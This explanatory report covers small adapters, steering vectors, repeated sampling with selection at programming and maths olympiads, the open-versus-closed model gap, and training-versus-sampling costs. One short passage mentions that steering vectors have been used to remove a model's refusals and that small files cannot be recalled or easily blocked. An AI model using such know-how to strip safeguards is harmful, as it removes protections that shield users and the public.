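An adapter is a small set of trained numbers that modifies a model's weight matrices. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries. In the smallest case, rank 1, A is a single column a and B a single row b. For an input x, the layer then computes

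Wx + a(b·x)

Because b·x is a single number, a rank-1 adapter acts as a steering vector, a, whose strength depends on the input, unlike that of a fixed vector.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters for every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used 1,000 chains of reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1, so this was distillation, not RL. They also trained all the weights of a second copy of the model on the same data.

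| Benchmark | Original | Rank-1 adapters | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The gains are large on two difficult benchmarks, and the original model was already competent and instruction-tuned, so format probably explains less of the improvement here. The 73% on AIME is eight more problems solved, out of a possible eleven. But the percentages compare the adapters with a model trained on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers acknowledge that training on more data may teach things their model lacks.

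This result weakens the argument that distillation must add skills the original model didn't have. The adapters contain less than 0.03% as many numbers as the model, yet they recovered most of what distillation on this dataset taught, so they more likely redirect existing abilities than store new ones. The hybrid's vectors may have failed with distilled models because they were too rigid. When the researchers used their adapters' directions as ordinary steering vectors, the results were inconclusive. The directions had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal size of an activation, and the model then tended to backtrack heavily.

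### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest addition that still works in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from breaking the model's matrix W into its main components, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many matrices can share. The file can be tiny because the recipient can rebuild everything else from their copy of the model and the random seed.

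With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. This is a striking figure, but the starting score is again doubtful. For a second experiment with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of about 4 points. The six-benchmark averages from that experiment are more informative:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
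|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the instruction-tuned model, 13 numbers recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full RL, and 196 recovered 87%. For the maths model, 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the gain. The first and last rows come from another group's tests, so part of each difference may be due to the set-up.

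Twenty-six bytes cannot hold a method for solving equations, so the training must be selecting among things the model can already do. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly be learning to write longer answers. They also explain why training so few numbers works with RL but not with imitation. In RL, if the model makes k attempts at a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks carry at most k bits of information. A model that learns by imitation has to absorb every detail of the example text, relevant or not. Imitation raised the GSM8K score to only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, against 95% for RL.

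Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their full performance. The researchers therefore expect that a handful will be enough to train very large models for many tasks, but nobody has shown this yet.

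### A small file still takes a training run

Training these vectors can take a lot of computation, even though the resulting file is small. In the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, generating 90,000 answers to train 26 bytes of parameters. Sinii and colleagues generated 2,048 answers for every update to their vectors. Freezing the weights saves memory, but the full model must still generate every answer, and the gradient must still pass back through its layers. Ward, Riechers and Shai avoided generating answers by training the model to imitate existing text, but they still used a machine with eight H200 chips. Cai and colleagues' method requires a model already trained with RL.

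The word "inference-time" is misleading for these vectors. The original weights stay untouched, but adding a constant to a layer's output has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, which is an ordinary trained parameter. Saving the vectors into the model file would produce the same answers. Whether a method counts as a weight change or as steering also doesn't depend on the size of the file or the cost of making it. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers count as a weight change, while Sinii and colleagues' 100,000 count as steering.

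Only the maker of a file pays for the training, and later users just need a copy. Approximate file sizes, at two bytes per number, are:

| File | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole model | 7.6 billion | 15 GB |
| Rank-1 adapters for a 32B model | under 10 million | under 20 MB |
| One vector per layer for a 7B model | about 100,000 | 200 KB |
| TinyLoRA for a 7B model | 13 | 26 bytes |

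### Sharing files that add capability

Ward, Riechers and Shai have made their adapters publicly available online. With adapters, a small organisation can use one copy of a large model for several purposes. A university could keep a 32-billion-parameter model in memory and switch between small adapter files for mathematics, programming and chemistry. Morris and colleagues point out that making adapters ten times smaller lets an operator keep ten times as many in memory.

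A file works properly only with the model it was made for. Sinii and colleagues moved their vectors between related models with the same number and size of layers. In the table, 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they made the model worse.

| Vectors trained on | Used in | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.94 |
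| Llama-3.1-8B base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.34 |

Vectors from a base model transferred fairly well to its instruction-tuned version, so people who have fine-tuned the same base in different ways could share one file. They would have to test it first, since transfer in other directions was often poor. A new generation of models with different dimensions would need newly trained vectors.

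The same properties help people who mean harm. Nobody can recall a 26-byte file once it is public, because it fits in a short message or on a piece of paper. Blocking known files might not help much either. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors one after another for a science benchmark, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the eighth still scored 62.0%, compared with 67.5% for the first. Belitsky and colleagues also cite earlier work that used steering vectors to remove a model's refusals.

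As with logit arithmetic, a small file adds little where a full reasoning model is free to download. It gives users something new when its maker trained it for a skill or a model that no public version covers. Even then, it can only bring out what the original weights make possible, so a file of 13 numbers can't supply a chemistry fact that the model never learned.

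## Many attempts and a way to choose: open models at the informatics olympiad

Repeated sampling needs no preparation, unlike a vector or adapter. But the model has to attempt the same problem many times, and a person or program then has to choose among the attempts. Repeated sampling also works on models that already have reasoning training, so users can start from the best model they can download.

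Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, applied this approach to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, the model has 116.8 billion parameters, uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token and runs on a single 80 GB graphics card. Samadi and colleagues obtained the first gold-medal score for an open-weight model at the IOI by generating 5,000 programs for each part of each problem.

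### What another attempt adds

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Large numbers of attempts matter most when p is very small:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 39% |

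The formula is too optimistic when p is an average over many problems. Suppose a model's average success rate per attempt is 2% across ten problems. If its chance is 2% on every problem, 100 attempts at each should solve eight or nine of them. If its chance is 20% on one problem and zero on the rest, the average is the same, but 100 attempts at each should solve only one. A model that misreads a question or doesn't know the algorithm it needs tends to fail in the same way each time.

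In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this effect. Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 7.1%, more than 300 times as many. That is below the roughly 86% expected if every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt. Across several tasks, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising over thousands of attempts.

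Generating many attempts and choosing among them is older than reasoning models. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote around 100,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. By 2024 researchers were studying how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the best division depends on the task. With the same compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved more school mathematics problems at least once than the 70-billion-parameter version did, but the larger model was nearly always the better choice for competitive programming.

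They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. Every model used the same open-source agent software to browse and edit code. Five attempts per bug with the open DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The five attempts counted as a success if any one of them passed the project's tests, so the comparison assumes the user has such tests.

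### Choosing 50 programs from thousands

The IOI limits how many programs a contestant can submit. In 2025 it set six problems worth 100 points each, divided among 2 to 12 subtasks. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem and kept their best score on each subtask. If a model writes 5,000 programs for a subtask and 10 are correct, 50 chosen at random will include a correct one only about 10% of the time.

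Samadi and colleagues call their selection procedure GenCluster. For each subtask it works like this:

1. The model writes 5,000 programs independently. The procedure discards any that do not compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The procedure keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers approve it, until it has 100 inputs.
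3. Every candidate runs on all 100 inputs. Programs that give identical outputs throughout go into the same group, and groups with an empty output drop out.
4. The program with the longest reasoning represents its group in a tournament. The model compares it with the representatives of ten randomly chosen groups and picks the better program each time. The number of wins decides the group's rank.
5. Submission starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and takes one program from each group in order of rank. Once the judge awards full marks for a subtask, the procedure moves to the next.

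Grouping avoids wasting submissions on programs that behave alike. It requires test inputs on which the programs might disagree, but not the correct outputs for those inputs. If the inputs miss rare cases, a faulty program can still end up in the same group as a correct one.

Samadi and colleagues found that the tournament did much better than simpler rules. Submitting programs from the largest groups first did about as well as choosing at random. On problems this hard, correct programs are rare, and the programs in the largest group often share the same mistake. Power sampling may fail on AIME for the same reason.

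### A gold medal by eight points

GenCluster scored 332.27 out of 600 with 50 programs per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000. The higher score was just above the gold threshold of 438.3 and would have ranked 26th. A closed system from OpenAI scored 533.29 at the same contest, and the human winner scored 591.23.

The gold medal is not very secure, because the margin of 8.45 points is smaller than the value of an average subtask (about 15 points) and the score comes from a single run. There is better evidence that the score rises with the number of programs, because the scores for smaller numbers of programs are averages over five runs. It took 100 times as many programs to add 114 points.

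Selection also got harder as the pool grew, and GenCluster scored further below what unlimited submissions would have earned. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked groups, but the 50 submissions have to cover every subtask of a problem. Problems have six or seven subtasks on average, which leaves about eight submissions for each subtask.

Repeated sampling did give its users a result they couldn't get just by downloading a model. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) later tested ten open models on the same contest with one attempt per problem. gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% of the marks, or about 244 points. The best of the ten, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%, or 396 points, which is still short of gold.

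The advantage of making many attempts may not last long, though. GLM-5.2 scored higher with one attempt per problem than gpt-oss-120b had with 50 programs per subtask. The 2025 problems had probably been public for months when GLM-5.2 was trained, so it may have seen solutions. Even so, waiting for a better model can save a lot of sampling.

### With and without a checker

GenCluster's score depends on the contest's judge, which tested up to 50 programs per problem and counted the best result for each subtask. A programmer with a good set of tests can also check attempts automatically, as can a mathematician who writes proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where software checks every step. One correct attempt among thousands is enough in these cases, and also for an attacker, who can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

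Most questions have no such checker. Brown and colleagues show how much this matters with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems:

| Way of choosing the final answer | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| The best of the voting and reward-model methods | 40.5% | 41.4% |

Here a reward model is a second model trained to rate answers. With 100 times as many attempts, the first model produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but voting and rating selected the correct answer for hardly any more problems than before. Voting works only when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

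An imperfect checker is also less reliable when correct answers are rarer, so it has to be stricter. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the others. In 1,000 attempts, it will accept about ten wrong answers and at most one correct one. More attempts don't help, because they add wrong answers in the same proportion.

Software can also be hard to check. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) classifies selection methods by the test data they need. Rejection sampling, which discards programs that fail a test, needs test inputs and their correct outputs, while majority voting needs only the inputs. The paper proposes a method that needs neither inputs nor outputs, which would be useful for new software that has no tests yet.

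### Revising programs after feedback

GenCluster writes all its programs before submitting any, so it uses the judge's scores only to determine when to stop. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues used the scores to guide further attempts in a procedure called GenCorrect. It works on a whole problem at once and runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another. The next round's prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three of the earlier programs.

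This takes at most 1,000 programs per problem, compared with an average of 32,500 for GenCluster. Ficek and colleagues used it with two open Nvidia models that they had trained further on programming contests. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, while Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. The scores are for the 2025 contest, where gold required 438.3:

| Model | One attempt | 200 attempts, perfect selection | GenCorrect, first round | GenCorrect, fifth round |
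|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before the extra training | 130 | 272 | not reported | not reported |
| Nano-CC | 291 | 461 | 361 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 505 | 344 | 502 |

Feedback added 108 points for the small model and 158 for the large one. The first column also shows the limits of sampling, since the original Nano model scored less with 200 attempts and perfect selection (272) than the trained version did in one attempt. That training was not cheap, as it used 1.2 million examples of reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model, but getting a better-trained model, where one is available, is a better first step than paying for more attempts.

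Detailed feedback seems to help more than a pass or fail. On the 12 problems of the 2025 university programming finals, where the judge reports only whether a program passes every test, the number of problems Nano-CC solved rose from 8.6 to 9.4 and then levelled off, while Ultra-CC's rose from 9.0 to 9.6.

The strongest result comes from the 2026 olympiad, where Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the contest, before the problems were public, so it cannot have memorised the solutions. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27 and gold required 361.12. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. Five later runs with the standard GenCorrect procedure averaged 521.7, and the lowest scored 495.0.

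To fit enough attempts into the contest, they compressed the model's weights to about four bits each. This lowered the single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made generation 3.7 times faster. They also had up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips available, many of them probably for speed. The system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, which comes to roughly 57 GPU-hours at the average length and speed they report. Someone without a deadline could spread that over a few days on a much smaller machine with enough memory for the model file, which is about 275 GB.

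Another open system has reached gold with a small model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a 30-billion-parameter model writes 40 programs per round, for up to 50 rounds on each subtask. The pipeline shows the model its earlier submissions and their marks. On one problem it passed 86 points within five rounds, or at most 200 programs.

### Proofs that the models grade themselves

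Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language have no automatic judge. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in which open models both write the proofs and grade them. The system uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the ordinary release, one fine-tuned on worked proofs and one trained by reinforcement learning.

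In the first round, the three models write 384 proofs of a problem, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies. The fine-tuned and RL versions then each grade every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are perfect. If none passes, the system sends up to 16 of the best proofs back to all three models with the graders' criticisms and asks for corrections. This can continue for eight rounds. The system then uses a separate set of 48 grades to choose among the finalists.

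Official IMO graders marked the proofs and gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than gold required. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The search had stopped early on exactly those four because the panel had accepted a proof for each. Self-grading therefore worked well where the models could solve the problem, but the internal grades were too high on the other two.

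Moshkov and colleagues tested the grading on 300 proofs from earlier problems. They used a jury of three closed models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) to determine which proofs were correct.

| Graders | Perfect grades required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
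| RL and fine-tuned versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and fine-tuned versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strictest rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. This makes sense here because a rejected proof can still go into the next round for revision, while a wrong proof that passes ends the search. The jury also overrated the two failed IMO proofs, so models from different companies can evidently miss the same errors, and the true rate of wrong acceptances could be higher than 1.1%.

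In the same project, attempts from one model were far from independent. On a development set of 30 problems, Moshkov and colleagues selected the best proof of each from a pool of first-round attempts and had the jury mark it, for a maximum of 210 points overall. With 128 attempts per problem from the RL version, the total was 135. Doubling the attempts to 256 raised it to 139. Adding 64 attempts from the fine-tuned version to the original 128 raised it to 159 and used slightly fewer tokens than doubling. Attempts from a second model with different weaknesses helped much more than further attempts from the first, and a small organisation can apply this lesson for free by downloading two models instead of one.

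### The price of one olympiad problem

GenCluster used about 7.3 billion tokens to write its programs and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. That makes 14.6 billion for six problems, or 2.43 billion per problem. LLM Reference, a price-comparison site, lists output prices for gpt-oss-120b from $0.18 to $0.60 per million tokens. At the lowest price, one problem costs

2,430 million-token units × $0.18 ≈ $440

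| Where the model runs | Price per million output tokens | One problem | All six problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | $0.18 | $440 | $2,600 |
| Google's Vertex | $0.36 | $880 | $5,300 |
| Together or Fireworks | $0.60 | $1,460 | $8,800 |

These figures are based on the output price for every token. Some of the tournament's tokens may be programs that the model reads, which would cost less. The table leaves out the wages of whoever builds the system and the cost of running the programs. One problem needs about 3.25 million test runs, which would take about 900 hours on one processor core if each run takes a second.

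Owning the hardware is cheaper per token only for those who keep it busy. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost for very large owners of Nvidia H100 chips at $0.05 to $0.08 per million tokens, or about $120 to $195 per problem. For a group with one graphics card, the main constraint would be time. Nvidia advertises up to 1.5 million tokens per second for this model on a rack of 72 newer GPUs. Even at its share of that peak speed, one of those GPUs would need about 32 hours per problem.

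The mathematics system used more expensive hardware time. Its six problems took about 4,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, or 459 to 1,388 hours each. At an assumed rent of $5 per GPU-hour, that is about $2,300 to $6,900 per problem. Much of this was avoidable, because the system finished every round it had started, even after finding an accepted proof. On the first problem, it found one after 12 GPU-hours and then used another 447. Stopping at the accepted proof on each of the four problems it solved would have cut their total from 2,151 GPU-hours to 611.

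A university group, a start-up or a determined individual could therefore afford to run GenCluster on an occasional hard problem, for about the price of a laptop. It is worth the money only if a correct answer is valuable and they have some way to recognise one. The software is another obstacle, though Moshkov and colleagues have released their models and code, and Ficek and colleagues plan to do the same.

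None of these users could offer the full procedure to the public. One attempt by gpt-oss-120b averages about 37,000 tokens and costs less than one cent at the lowest price, so GenCluster multiplies the cost of an answer by about 65,000. A service handling 1,000 problems a day would pay around $440,000 a day for tokens. It could afford ten attempts and a vote, which would cost about seven cents per question, but voting helps least on the problems the model rarely gets right.

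## What smaller organisations can download or train instead

A small organisation that wants better reasoning can change a model as it runs, download a better model, or pay for a short training run. For most purposes in December 2026, downloading gives the best results for the least money. Training has also become cheap enough to compete with several inference-time methods.

### The leading open-weight models

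The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the strongest American one. The sizes and licences below come mostly from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference site by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The prices come from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Shivam's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026), and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site.

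| Model | Released (2026) | Parameters: total / active | Memory for the weights at 4 bits each | Licence | Price per million tokens: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 1,400 GB | Moonshot's own | $2 / $10 |
| Amazon Ergo | December | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | 550 GB | Amazon's own | $1 / $3 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | 1.02 trillion / 42 billion | 510 GB | MIT | not found |
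| Mistral Large 4 | October | 1 trillion / 52 billion | 500 GB | Mistral's own | not found |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 748 billion / 16 billion | 374 GB | MIT | $0.15 / $0.60 |

All five are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. A model needs enough memory for its total parameters, but the computation for each token depends on how many are active.

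The licences place few restrictions on small users. The MIT licence has almost no conditions. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot requires a separate agreement only from companies that sell the model as a service and bill more than $20 million a year. Amazon allows commercial use and modification, subject to its acceptable-use policy.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 belongs in the same group. The previous week's ranking from IT之家 lists it at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the financial company Revolut runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers, and 2,000 of its engineers program with it.

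It is less clear whether smaller organisations can download its successor, GLM-5.4. Z.ai launched the model in November without releasing the weights, and promised to publish them after work on safety, but gave no date. By 3 December, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) labelled it open-weight and listed seven companies selling access. Those companies must have some arrangement to run the model, but that doesn't establish that anyone can download it.

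Few small organisations could run any of these models on their own machines. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* puts the minimum hardware at four Nvidia GB300 chips for Ergo's 4-bit version and 16 GPUs for the full-precision version. At an assumed rent of $5 per GPU-hour, four chips cost $480 a day. That would buy 160 million output tokens from Amazon's hosting service, so self-hosting saves money only for organisations that use the model very heavily. A hospital or a bank might still pay extra to keep its data in-house.

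Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. Ergo's output tokens cost 70% less than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but its average cost on Amazon's internal software tasks was only 11% lower, at $1.41 against $1.58 (Amazon, 2026). One likely reason is that Ergo used more tokens.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

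"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the delay grew to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a newer but similar figure, using a different composite index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

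Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared two sets of benchmarks and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the delay would be nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

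Amazon's results show how much the gap between two models can change from a public test to a private one. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon kept private, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. The two tests also differ in ways other than secrecy, and Amazon has an interest in a test on which Ergo beats every other open model. But Ergo scored 20 points below Opus on the private test, so that test hardly favours open models in general.

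For everyday questions the gap may matter little. IT之家's ranking uses votes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rating of 1,483 and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. On a standard Elo scale, a difference of 44 points means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. These votes measure preference, and voters would miss many errors in a long proof or a large program.

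A delay of a few months is short compared with the time it takes to build and test a new sampling method. The delay is longer in some fields, including cybersecurity, where Epoch puts it at six to seven months.

### Models for a single graphics card

Much smaller models are more relevant to someone with one computer. A 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Raschka's gallery includes two recent models of about this size, Inkling 2 Mini, with 26.4 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company Nous Research fine-tuned. Both are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

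The card must also hold the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Inkling 2 Mini stores 192 KiB per token at 16-bit precision, so 32,768 tokens of text and reasoning need 6 GiB. The Qwen model stores 64 KiB per token and needs 2 GiB. Both models fit on the card with caches of this size, but neither would at its maximum context length. Inkling uses only part of its network for each token, while the Qwen model uses all of its network, so Inkling does about a fifth as much computation per token.

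Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer GPUs were matching frontier performance within a year. If that has continued, a person with a gaming computer can now run a model comparable to the best closed models of late 2025, at least on benchmarks.

The inference-time methods look weak compared with small reasoning models. ThinkLogit used 35 billion parameters to score 22.5% on AIME 2024. Feng and colleagues measured 72.5% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning model, whose weights take about 2 GB at 4 bits. Feng's test conditions were more generous, but not by nearly enough to explain the 50-point gap.

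### What a small training run costs

Training a frontier model from the beginning is out of reach for these users, but teaching an existing model to reason better can be surprisingly cheap. Several projects have published their costs:

| Project | What it trained | Reported cost | AIME 2024 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (2025) | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on 1,000 examples of long reasoning | 7 GPU-hours (H100) | 26.7 → 50.0 |
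| DeepScaleR (2025) | A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, by RL | 3,800 GPU-hours (A100), about $4,500 | 28.8 → 43.1 |
| Tina (2025) | A low-rank adapter for the same distilled model, by RL | $9, including evaluation | 43.3 after training |
| Feng and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-1.7B, guided by the difference between two small models | 32 GPU-hours (A100) | 48.3 → 58.3 |

Tina, which trained a low-rank adapter, reached almost the same score as DeepScaleR from the same starting model at 1/500 of the cost. The comparison is rough, because 30 AIME problems are too few to distinguish models with such close scores, and the teams used different training data and test settings. Still, it suggests that a low-rank adapter can be enough for RL on a small model.

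These figures leave out most of the work. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples for s1 from a pool of about 59,000 that someone first had to collect. A team also pays for failed runs, evaluation and its own time. Two days of an engineer's work could easily cost more than the computing in three of the four projects.

The projects also relied heavily on large developers' work. DeepScaleR and Tina began with a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The s1 examples contained reasoning written by a Google model. Feng and colleagues started with a Qwen model that could already reason, and used an existing RL-trained model as part of their guide. A thousand examples can bring out or improve reasoning in a well-trained model, but these projects provide no evidence that a small team could cheaply create that ability from scratch.

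### When training becomes cheaper than sampling

An organisation choosing between a training run and an inference-time method can compare their total costs. Suppose training costs F and an ordinary answer from the unmodified model costs c. The inference-time method uses m_i times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, and the trained model uses m_t times as many. After N queries, the two costs are:

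inference-time method: N × c × m_i

training: F + N × c × m_t

Training is cheaper once N exceeds

F / (c × (m_i − m_t))

Power sampling had a multiplier of 8.84 on MATH500, and m_t is 1 if the trained model's answers are the same length as before. If F is $1,000 and c is one cent, training becomes cheaper after 1,000 / (0.01 × 7.84), or about 12,800 queries. If the trained model's answers are five times as long, as sometimes happens with reasoning models, training becomes cheaper after about 26,000 queries. If its multiplier is as high as power sampling's, training never recovers its cost.

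A short answer can cost much less than one cent. The average MATH500 answer in the power-sampling experiment had 679 tokens, which cost about a hundredth of a cent at gpt-oss-120b's lowest price of $0.18 per million tokens. The next table uses that price and the training costs above. Where a project reported only GPU-hours, its training cost is based on an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The last column covers answers of 8,192 tokens, for which power sampling takes about 40 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

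| Training run | Cost | Break-even, 679-token answers | Break-even, 8,192-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina | $9 | 9,400 queries | 160 queries |
| s1 | $14 | 14,600 queries | 240 queries |
| Feng and colleagues | $64 | 67,000 queries | 1,100 queries |
| DeepScaleR | $4,500 | 4.7 million queries | 78,000 queries |

These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They use one token price for models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, although no single price fits both. The formula also assumes that training and sampling give equally good answers, which is often untrue. For example, power sampling brought no consistent improvement on AIME, where long answers are most common.

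Even so, for a few thousand short questions, sampling costs less in computing than training does. Compared with the cheaper training runs, it saves at most a few dollars, so the choice should depend on which method works better and is easier to set up. In almost any service that regularly generates long answers, a cheap training run pays for itself within days.

Training pays for itself much sooner when it replaces heavy sampling. GenCluster cost about $440 per olympiad problem at the lowest token price, so a $100,000 training run would recover its cost after about 230 problems if the trained model matched those results without heavy sampling. Training can also replace a good part of the search, as it did for Ficek and colleagues' smaller model.

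For an organisation that downloads a model, F is close to zero. A ready-made reasoning model is therefore cheaper from the first query if it uses fewer tokens than the inference-time method and costs about the same per token.

### Who pays for inference

Moonshot paid to train Kimi K3.1 Pro once, and everyone who runs the model benefits. An inference-time method such as power sampling uses extra tokens on every answer, so each organisation that uses it has a higher hosting bill or needs more time on its own graphics card. If one of them trained the same improvement into a model and shared it, the others could stop using power sampling.

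This cost is falling. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold each year. Better hardware, more efficient models and competition between sellers all contributed. If the price kept falling fivefold a year, an answer that needs 8.84 times the usual computation would cost the same in about 16 months as an ordinary answer does today.

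Falling prices make sampling more affordable, so more queries are needed to justify a training run, since c is in the denominator of the formula. They give sampling little cost advantage over a downloaded model, because both get cheaper. Metro Libre reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token than Kimi K3, which came out a few months earlier and scores lower.

Organisations that host a model themselves benefit from only part of this decline, because they can switch to more efficient models but their existing graphics cards don't get faster.

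### Where inference-time methods still widen access

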